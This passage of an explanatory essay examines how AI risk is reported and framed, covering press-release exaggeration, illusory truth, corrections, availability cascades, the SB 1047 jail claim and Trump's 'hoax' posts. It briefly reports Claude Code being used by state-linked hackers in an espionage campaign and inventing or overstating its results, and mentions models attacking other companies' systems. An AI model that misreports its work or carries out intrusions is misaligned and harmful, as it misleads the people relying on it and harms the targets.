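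Cheng, Gligorić, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) devised a way to measure this kind of language, in *AnthroScore*. Their program hides the name of a system in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is

A = log(P_human / P_non-human)

where P_human is the probability of a pronoun such as "he" or "she", and P_non-human that of "it". A positive score means that the sentence reads as though it were about a person. "Grok apologised to the victims" would probably score higher than "Grok returned an error message". They found that human-like language in computing research had risen over 15 years, that papers on language models had the most of it, and that news headlines had more than the papers they reported on. So journalists add to the tendency, but researchers were already writing this way. The score cannot tell whether a particular description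 is wrong, and the effect of such wording on readers is a separate matter that needs experiments.

### Company claims that nobody outside could check

Rudd's remark reached the public on a senator's authority, and reporters could not examine the test. They are in much the same position when an AI company describes an incident that only it has seen. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

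The percentage depends on what one counts. Suppose an attack has 100 steps, and software carries out 90 of them while a person chooses the target and approves each escalation. The attack is 90 per cent automated by number of steps, but a person makes the most important decisions. "AI did 90 per cent of the work" is therefore quite a different claim from "AI ran the attack by itself". Anthropic also reported that Claude had often overstated its results and sometimes invented data, so the hackers had to check its work. A short article can easily omit this, though it bears directly on how much the AI could do alone.

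Anthropic's announcement also contained a factual error. It first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Any outlet that had repeated the original figure could hardly have caught the error, since only Anthropic had the records.

Goodin (2025), in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, reported that outside security specialists doubted Anthropic's account, partly because hackers had used automated tools for years. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that defenders normally share to help others look for the same attackers. Senator Chris Murphy still wrote that AI was "going to destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was "being played"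 by people who wanted regulation to eliminate freely available models. Murphy's claim went far beyond the incident, and LeCun gave no evidence that anyone had made up the attack.

AI systems have since become much better at hacking, and few people would now find an attack of this kind surprising. That makes Anthropic's general account more plausible but doesn't confirm the percentages. These are unchecked, though not necessarily false, so an outlet can write "Anthropic estimates" instead of stating them as fact, and tell readers that nobody else has seen the records.

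### A real problem made to look smaller

Leaving things out can also make an incident look less serious than it was. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

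Cruise truthfully told reporters that a human driver had caused the accident and that its own car had braked hard. But it didn't mention the dragging, and the video it showed reporters ended before that point. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors, concluded that Cruise's leaders had been fixated on correcting misleading early reports that blamed the taxi for the accident. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars later that month. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

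Leaving the authorised test out of the Mythos story made the event seem more alarming, whereas Cruise's account left out a fact that made the event much worse. A reader who corrects only for exaggeration would have rightly doubted "NSA confirms" but believed Cruise.

### How much exaggeration begins in the press release

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths, Boivin and colleagues (2014) used health research to test the common assumption that journalists exaggerate careful statements by scientists and companies. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and 668 related news stories. They counted an exaggeration wherever a release or a news story made a stronger claim than the paper.

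| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers more direct than the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A result in animals presented as true of people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the universities' press releases. Journalists added some of their own, as the last column shows, but far less often. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases received more coverage than accurate ones.

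The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings independently. Adams, Challenger, Bratton and colleagues (2019) therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*, with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They suggested more accurate wording for a random selection of the releases. News headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of cases when the researchers had suggested changes to the release, and in 52 per cent when they had not. Press offices did not always accept the changes, which weakened the comparison. When the researchers compared releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60 per cent for those with accurate wording and 32 per cent for the rest. That comparison was no longer random, because the offices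 that accepted the changes may have differed in other ways from those that did not. Accurate wording did not appear to reduce coverage.

The third row of the table is the closest match for AI, because a result in a staged scenario may not hold in ordinary use, just as a result in mice may not hold for people. Reporters covering a lab's announcement also work much as health reporters do, often on deadline and from a text that the interested party wrote. News stories therefore seem likely to repeat most overstatements in a lab's announcements.

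Even so, the study's numbers should not be applied to AI labs. Sumner and colleagues could check every release against a peer-reviewed paper. A lab usually writes both the announcement and the technical report behind it, so comparing the two would reveal exaggeration added by the press office but not an error that appears in both. Labs also have commercial reasons to overstate what a model can do and to understate what went wrong, whereas the study only looked for claims that were too strong. The study also does not describe the Mythos case, which started with a senator's speech and grew on social media without any press release. A comparable study of AI would have to follow claims through both posts and articles, and count omissions like Cruise's.

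### Telling a false report from a disputed summary

Sometimes the person in a story calls it absurd and the outlet stands by it, as happened on 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report headlined "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", described a disagreement over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It said that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken up for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

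Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Within nine hours, Axios also covered his objection in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), including his complaint that rival executives were taking "vibes-based" positions.

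A report is false if it says something happened that did not. "NSA confirms a breach" is false because the NSA did not confirm one. A summary can be unfair even when all its facts are right, in which case the dispute is over how to interpret them. Readers can distinguish a false report from an unfair summary by splitting the story into separate claims and checking which ones the denial contradicts.

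The Axios story makes at least three claims. The first is that some employees hold the view described. Amodei's statement about his own beliefs does not contradict this, because a chief executive can disagree with his staff. The second is that Amodei made the earlier remarks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address those remarks. The third is that the employees' view and his remarks amount to an "Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency", and this is the claim he and Axios disagree about.

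That last claim is also the weakest, because it attributes to the company a view that the article reported only for some of its employees. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios also used "free will" in the headline and "agency" in the page title, but these mean different things. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate has handed over a decision and still has free will. "Handing over some decisions" would have described the debate more accurately, though it would have made a much less interesting headline.

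Amodei's reply distinguished letting AI govern people, which he opposes, from letting it carry out particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, lists his examples of tasks that could save many lives, including driving cars and designing cancer drugs. His earlier remarks about life-critical decisions could refer to either. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions when it brakes, but it does not govern its passengers. Both parties could therefore be accurate about what he said. He also complained about loose language from competitors, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him on that, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*.

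On this evidence, the headline was an overstatement, but nobody has shown that the reporting under it was false. The full text of Amodei's earlier remarks could change that. If he was talking about cars and medicine, and Axios presented his words as a view on who should govern, then Axios took the quotation out of context, as happened with Warner's.

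## Why a repeated claim can outlast its correction

Natural News was still reporting a Mythos breach after Shashank Joshi had corrected the story. People tend to believe statements they have encountered before, and they may keep reasoning from a claim even after accepting that it is false. Many people who see a false claim never see the correction, and others keep repeating the claim because the people around them do. These problems need different remedies, since better wording doesn't help people who never see the correction.

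### Familiar statements seem truer

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked college students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true. The statements were plausible but obscure, for example that basketball became an Olympic sport in 1925. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, and 20 of the statements appeared every time. The average rating of these 20 rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, and ratings rose for both true and false statements. Ratings of the statements that appeared only once did not change.

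People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a sentence is easier to process the second time, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. They are often right, because most of what they read is true, but repetition makes false claims easier to process too.

Knowing the right answer only partly protects people from believing a repeated falsehood. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) used statements such as "A sari is the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots". Some participants found that sentence more believable after repetition even though they could name the kilt when asked. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the same pattern on a political subject, among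 people whose existing views should have made them resist the claims.

The effect is small on average. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They expressed the results as a standardised difference, which in simplified form is

g = (M_repeated − M_new) / s

where M_repeated and M_new are the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements, and s is the standard deviation of the ratings. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, g came to 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. For news headlines g was only 0.17, or about 55 per cent. Headlines resemble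 coverage of AI more than trivia do, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

Repetition had a much smaller effect on how true a statement seemed when people had to judge its truth as soon as they first met it (g = 0.10) than when they read or listened passively (g = 0.47), as most people do when they scroll through a feed. General warnings that some of the statements might be false made no reliable difference. Telling people that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, so that they rated the repeated statement as less true than a new one. Even a phrase such as "it is unlikely that" seemed to do this, although that result comes from only seven measurements.

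Repeating a claim makes it seem truer, but each further repetition adds less. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia up to 27 times. Truth ratings kept rising, but the second encounter raised them most. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found the effect immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, though it shrank with the delay. If these results carry over to political news, the saturation coverage of September 2026 made both "could kill us all" and "hoax" sound somewhat truer for a few weeks, and people who saw either phrase 50 times were not much more affected than people who saw it five times. Accounts paid to repeat a line could produce the effect too, since it doesn't require the speakers to be sincere.

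### Reasoning from a claim that people know is false

A person can accept a correction and still use the false claim to explain events. Johnson and Seifert (1994) named this effect in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*. Participants read short messages about a warehouse fire that might have started with a short circuit in a closet. One message said someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and a later one said the closet had been empty. A comparison group read only that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but people who had read about the flammable materials referred to them more often when they explained the fire.

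In further experiments in the same paper, an immediate correction worked no better than a late one. The false information kept its influence when it offered a cause for the fire, but not when the story mentioned it in passing. A correction that supplied a different plausible cause worked better than a plain denial. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* attributes this to the gap that a denial leaves in the story. Readers seem to prefer a story with a discredited cause to one with no cause. An alternative cause fills the gap, though in most later experiments it reduced the false information's influence without removing it.

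In the Mythos case, telling readers only that the NSA did not confirm a breach leaves them wondering what the senator was talking about. Explaining that the senator was describing an authorised test that found weaknesses answers that question.

The original experiment reported a very large effect, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations between the groups. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated it with 44 French speakers and confirmed the result. They also describe a complicating finding by Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers, who changed what the comparison group read. This group read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty, rather than just that the closet was empty. They mentioned the paint and gas as often as people who had read the false message first. Some of what looks like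 lingering belief may therefore be suggestion, which a denial can also cause.

Across the wider literature, the effect is much smaller than in the first experiment. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The false claim's remaining influence after a correction was a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. This influence was larger when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times before the correction, and when the correction came late. All of these conditions are common in political news. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, which is a good reason for outlets and politicians to correct their own mistakes rather than leave that to opponents.

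### Corrections usually help

Corrections can still help despite both effects. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found a moderate average benefit across 65 studies, with a correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the false claim less. The correlation was only 0.15 for political claims. It was 0.14 for misinformation already in circulation, compared with 0.48 for stories that researchers had made up. A correction of a well-known political claim about AI would probably do less than the average suggests.

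In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a more discouraging result, that attempts to debunk science-related misinformation were "on average, not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average mixed two different comparisons. Suppose M is belief among people who saw only the false claim, K is belief among people who also saw the correction, and C is belief among people who saw neither. Then

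correction effect = M − K

persistence effect = K − C

Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effects a minus sign and averaged them with the correction effects. A result near zero therefore means that the two were about equal in size, so the correction undid about half of the false claim's effect. This is only a rough reading, because just 28 per cent of the experiments measured both effects.

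In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the method, partly because it offset publication bias, but agreed that corrections matter. They estimated the effect of correction alone at 0.39 standard deviations. The two teams also disagreed about how many of the 52 papers citing the 2023 article took it to show that corrections do little or nothing. Butler and her colleagues counted 18, while Chan and Albarracín counted six. By either count, some specialists had taken a finding that corrections do not remove the whole effect of misinformation to mean that corrections do not work.

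Corrections do not make the average reader believe a false claim more firmly. The idea that they backfire in this way became popular after *When Corrections Fail* (Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, 2010) reported that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed them. Later experiments mostly failed to find such an effect. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, including divisive issues where backfire seemed most likely, and found none that triggered it. Some individuals may still react this way, but fear of backfire is a poor reason to leave a false claim uncorrected.

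The format of a correction also doesn't seem to matter much, though some advisers recommend stating the fact before the myth to avoid reinforcing the myth. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* that providing a correction at all is far more important than its format.

### Corrections that reach too few people

A correction can only help people who see it. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 chains of reposts on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, each starting from a story that fact-checking organisations had rated. False stories were 70 per cent more likely than true ones to be reposted, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts did not explain the gap, because they spread true and false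 stories at about the same rate.

The main weakness is the sample. Fact-checkers choose doubtful stories that are already attracting attention, so even the true stories were ones that somebody had found hard to believe. The comparison therefore leaves out most ordinary news, such as an accurate report of an election result. Vosoughi and his colleagues repeated the analysis on about 13,000 other chains that student assistants had checked, and got similar results. This makes the selection less worrying, but the sample still doesn't represent all news. The study also compared false stories with unrelated true ones, so it did not measure how many people saw a falsehood and then its correction.

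A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 10 million people see a false claim about AI and 30 per cent of them believe it, which makes 3 million believers. If a correction reaches a share r of the audience, chosen at random, and removes a share e of the belief among those it reaches, the number of remaining believers is

B = 3,000,000 × (1 − r × e)

| Invented correction | People it reaches | Belief it removes among them | Believers left |
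|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 million | Half | 2.85 million |
| Perfect | 1 million | All | 2.70 million |
| Ordinary, with wider reach | 5 million | Half | 2.25 million |

Making the correction convince everyone who sees it would persuade another 150,000 people, while showing the existing version to five times as many people would persuade another 600,000. Reach and strength count equally in the formula, but a correction that already works half the time can at most double its strength, while one that reaches a tenth of the audience can increase its reach up to tenfold.

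The assumption of a random audience favours the correction, because people who follow fact-checkers are probably less likely to have believed the claim. If only 10 per cent of the million people who saw the ordinary correction had believed the claim, the correction would persuade 50,000 people instead of 150,000, leaving 2.95 million believers. The calculation also ignores people who later hear the claim again.

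### Repeating a claim to fit in

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) examines how people influence one another's beliefs, rather than how each person decides alone. It builds on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, a striking event leads some people to voice a belief. Others take it up, and each person who repeats it makes it easier to recall and so more plausible.

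People join in repeating a claim for different reasons. Some know little about the subject and reasonably treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Others have doubts but stay quiet or say they agree, because they want approval or fear criticism. This is a reputational cascade. It makes corrections less effective in a way that memory experiments cannot detect, because a correction may persuade people in private without changing what they say in public, so everyone else keeps hearing agreement.

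The article mainly presents a theory and illustrates it with cases. Its three main examples of costly mistakes are the alarms over toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, and over the crash of TWA Flight 800. Calling these mistakes requires judging how large the dangers were. But Kuran and Sunstein also count the struggle for black civil rights in the United States as an example of a cascade, and write that campaigns to start one often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

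The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called the article's idea the most important he has encountered in 20 years. In *Availability Cascades*, he introduces it with a quotation from the journalist H. L. Mencken about politicians who keep the public alarmed with imaginary hobgoblins. But the theory applies to reassurance as much as to alarm. If AI company executives sound calmer in the press than in private, as Coxon reported, social pressure was holding back a warning, and the "preference cascade" among his colleagues may have been a reputational cascade breaking down. In a lab where most people voice alarm, social pressure could also keep an employee who thinks extinction is very unlikely from saying so.

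Comparing public statements with anonymous answers from the same group would help to tell these cases apart. If lab employees gave the same probabilities in both, reputational pressure would be a poor explanation of what they say, though they could still have copied their beliefs from one another.

### The claim that SB 1047 would jail AI developers

A false claim about an AI bill shows how these processes can combine. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to establish "guardrails for the most powerful AI models", according to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That June, the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter against it. The letter told legislators that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's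 AI regulation bill* reports. More than 130 start-up founders signed, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

The bill did contain a criminal penalty. It required developers to make certain statements to the state under penalty of perjury, including, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, whether a model could reasonably have hazardous capabilities. But perjury in California means deliberately stating something one knows to be false, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out. A developer could therefore have gone to prison for lying to the state. The letter instead attached the prison sentence to failing to foresee how a criminal would use a model, which could not have been perjury if the failure was honest.

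In an open letter on 1 July, Wiener called the claim "categorically false" and explained that good-faith mistakes are not perjury. By the standard of the warehouse experiments, this was a good correction because it told readers why the bill mentioned a crime instead of only denying the accusation. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had campaigned separately against the bill, still opposed it and wrote to Wiener on 2 August that it would hinder innovation and investment.

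Some opponents made a more careful argument. Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law that developers cannot know a model's capabilities before training it. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from Chamber of Progress, a group that represents technology companies, describes a hypothetical hacker who uses a model to write one convincing email for an attack on a power plant, and warns that the developer might face a perjury investigation. An investigation is expensive and frightening even if it ends without charges, so a small company could reasonably dislike the provision. It is still very different from going to jail for an honest mistake, and Chamber of Progress was raising the threat of perjury after Wiener had objected to it.

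In mid-August, Wiener accepted amendments that made false statements a civil matter instead of a crime, after which nobody could go to jail under the bill. The amendments also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that some critics said would have "police powers" over researchers. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. His stated reasons did not involve jail, so the record does not show that the false claim defeated the bill. The claim may have helped change the text, though the amendments also addressed objections unrelated to perjury.

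It is harder to say which of the four mechanisms kept the claim going. No poll seems to have asked Californians whether they believed it before or after Wiener's letter, and without one nobody can measure illusory truth or continued influence. The 130 signatures could reflect an informational cascade, since few founders would have read a long bill closely and they trust Y Combinator. Some may have signed to stay on good terms with an important investor. Others may have disliked the bill and accepted the wording of the letter they signed without much thought.

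The wider campaign against the bill shows the pattern more clearly. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely, a sharp critic of the bill's opponents, traces how criticism of the bill spread. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress criticised it using claims that Lovely calls false. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, cited these critics when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter of opposition. Anyone counting the bill's critics would find at least four apparently separate judgements, although the later ones relied partly on the earlier ones. From outside, this looks like an informational cascade, but OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome and may have cited Pelosi for her influence without having learned anything from her.

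### A one-in-ten chance of extinction

Readers could easily check the jail claim by comparing it with the bill. Nobody can do this with an estimate like Hubinger's, that AI has at least a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction. There is no settled answer that a fact-checker could use to correct him or those who think the chance is negligible.

Time will not settle the question either, unless the worst happens. Take someone who is evenly split between two views, that the chance of extinction within ten years is 10 per cent and that it is 1 per cent. Ten years pass and humanity is still here. The first view gave that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so confidence in the first should fall only from 50 per cent to

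0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48

Survival is only weak evidence against the higher estimate. Better evidence would be, for example, whether researchers find ways to align more capable models.

Repetition can nevertheless make an estimate of AI risk more convincing, even if nobody can verify it. Ye and colleagues found an illusory truth effect of 0.31 for unverifiable statements, such as opinions, which was not reliably different from the effect for true or false ones. However, the effect seems to depend on how people label the statement. *That's just like, your opinion, man* reports that people found repeated opinions more truthful if they had first sorted them by topic, but not if they had first identified them as opinions. "Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimates the chance at more than 10 per cent" should therefore be less prone to the effect than "AI has a 10 per cent chance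 of killing everyone", and "Trump calls the fears a hoax" should be less prone to it than "AI fears are a hoax".

These experiments used general and political opinions. Ye and colleagues list materials ranging from trivia and headlines to conspiracy theories and advertisements, with no separate category for AI, so applying any of these results to AI risk is an extrapolation. Claims about extinction are more frightening than trivia, and many people already have a political view of them, which could matter. An experimenter could show people both warnings and dismissals, some of them twice, and see whether both kinds gained equally from repetition.

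An outlet can still correct errors in how it reports a contested estimate. If a headline says "scientists put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent", a reader can check which scientists, over what period and what they were asked. For instance, an outlet would be making a correctable error if it took the 10 per cent from the 2022 AI Impacts survey without mentioning that the question specified loss of human control. Calling the warnings a proven hoax would also be a correctable error, because a disagreement about probability does not show that anyone is lying.

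Readers can also ask whether several estimates are independent. Ten researchers who each arrive at 10% after separate study provide more evidence than ten who heard the number from the same colleague. Newspapers rarely report how a researcher arrived at a figure, and the researcher may not know how much of it came from other people.

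## How the same facts are framed to support different conclusions

People would still argue about AI even if every false statement about it were corrected. Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump could agree on exactly what happened in the summer's hacking incidents and still disagree about what to do, because each would mention the incidents alongside different facts. Researchers call this kind of selection "framing".

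### Two kinds of framing

Many researchers use the definition that the political scientist Robert Entman gave in *Framing* (1993). People frame a subject when they select some aspects of it and make them stand out in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, the moral judgement it deserves and the remedy. Coxon's thread has all four parts. The problem is AI that could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the cause is a race in which no lab trusts its rivals. The moral judgement is that the labs are gambling with other people's lives, and the remedy might be a temporary ban on improving models. Many texts contain only two or three of the four. Entman added that what writers leave out matters as much as what they include.

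Sometimes the wording alone changes what people choose. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
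|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | One-third chance that all 600 live, two-thirds that none do | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds that all 600 do | 22% |

The two certain options are identical, since 600 − 400 = 200. The two gambles are also identical, and each saves an average of 1/3 × 600 = 200 people. Yet most students chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. This is equivalence framing, which presents the same information in different words. An AI example would be describing the same risk as "a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone" or "a 90 per cent chance that it does not".

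In emphasis framing, each side selects different true facts. Most framing of AI is emphasis framing, partly because equivalence framing needs a figure that both sides accept, and people who disagree about AI rarely agree on one. They also tend to talk about different things. Coxon wrote about deaths and the race between labs, while Trump wrote about China and data centres.

The distinction affects how to judge people who change their minds. The students in the disease experiment had no good reason to answer differently, because both groups had the same information. But someone who supports a pause on AI and then learns how advanced Chinese labs are has learned something relevant, and may reasonably change their mind.

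### Frames, factual claims and lies

Evidence can show whether a factual claim, such as "OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face", is true. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. A frame combines several claims and leaves others out, so a fact-checker may find no error in any of its sentences. A critic has to point to a relevant fact that the frame omits.

The word "hoax" frames the debate, but it also makes a factual claim that the people giving the warnings are deliberately deceiving the public. That claim could be wrong even if AI turns out to be safe, because they could be sincere but mistaken. Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic, and several colleagues put their names to similar views, which suggests that they meant what they said. By the same standard, calling Trump's post a lie would require evidence about what he believed.

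### Six frames of AI risk

The table sets out six common frames in Entman's four parts, as the people who use them might put them.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | People may build AI that they cannot control | Labs race to build it before they know how to align it | Nobody has the right to take this risk for everyone | Slow down until safety research catches up |
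| Present harms | AI already discriminates, costs jobs and helps fraudsters | Companies and public bodies use it with too few checks | People with the least power suffer most | Enforce and extend laws on discrimination, work and fraud |
| Race with China | An authoritarian state could lead the world in AI | Rules and delays hold back American labs | Giving up the lead would endanger free countries | Remove barriers and build faster |
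| Industry hype | The public believes exaggerated claims about AI | Companies profit when their products seem all-powerful | Selling through fear is dishonest | Demand evidence, and regulate what AI does now |
| Corporate recklessness | Companies build systems that they cannot keep safe | They face commercial pressure and weak oversight | Owners take the gains while the public bears the risk | Binding rules, outside inspection and legal liability |
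| Hoax or manufactured panic | False alarm threatens a valuable industry | Donors, political opponents or large companies stir up fear | Deceiving the public is wrong | Ignore the alarm and keep building |

The best argument for the extinction frame is that people usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents, and nobody would be left to learn from an accident that caused extinction. The frame therefore doesn't depend on extinction being likely.

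People who stress present harms can point to actual victims. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) describes a case from news coverage in which a woman who was eight months pregnant was wrongfully arrested after facial recognition software matched her to a carjacking suspect. Laws against such harms would be useful whatever happens with superintelligence.

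The Trump administration's original AI policy centered on the race with China. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's AI adviser for the first year of his second term, helped build the policy around the idea that China, rather than catastrophic risk, was the overriding threat. In 2026 the White House planned a 90-day review of frontier models. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and that the review could slow American labs as China raced ahead, and Trump weakened the plan. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks has also equated arguments for more safety measures with deliberately abandoning the race.

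The more persuasive form of the argument is that AI may be dangerous, but an American pause would not stop Chinese labs, so the danger would remain and the United States would have less influence over it. Amodei proposes an understanding with authoritarian governments to address the same concern. Chinese officials use this frame too. On 13 September, China's minister of state security called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", according to RTL Today.

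People who see industry hype often describe language models as "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models repeat patterns in text without understanding them. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) suggest that scandals such as Theranos, a start-up that exaggerated what its technology could do, strengthen this frame. Suspicion of companies' motives is reasonable when they are preparing to sell shares. But the argument that the systems cannot do much is now weak, because a model that breaks into another company's computers is dangerous whether or not it understands anything.

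The corporate recklessness frame does not depend on any view about superintelligence, since someone can think that OpenAI ran a careless test without believing that AI will ever threaten humanity. Walker (2026) uses this frame in *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* when reporting experts' view that AI companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves.

People often combine frames. Coxon joined extinction to corporate recklessness, and Trump joined the hoax to the race with China.

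### Trump's posts and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Trump published six posts about AI on 14 September. In one he called himself "the Hoax Buster", and he compared the warnings about AI to the investigation of his links with Russia and to what he called the "Global Warming Scam". He described opponents of the technology as "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, sees the posts as rewriting a complex debate in the language of hoaxes and traitors that Trump's movement has used for a decade.

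The posts also contained factual claims without sources. Trump claimed that Chinese President Xi Jinping had recently promised not to obstruct AI but, as Stan points out, did not say where Xi had made this promise. He also wrote that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in Finnish data centres, but Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

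Trump's main argument was to ask why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that could bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance had suggested an answer in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, when he said that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. But Vance's answer is inconsistent with the premise of Trump's question. If the rules would bankrupt Anthropic, Amodei has no selfish reason to want them, and asking for them is evidence that he is sincere. He might have a selfish reason if they would mainly burden smaller companies, but then they would not bankrupt Anthropic. Deciding between these possibilities requires looking at what a particular rule would cost companies of different sizes.

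According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks had made a more detailed case in November 2025, when he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that promotes using evidence to do the most good. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

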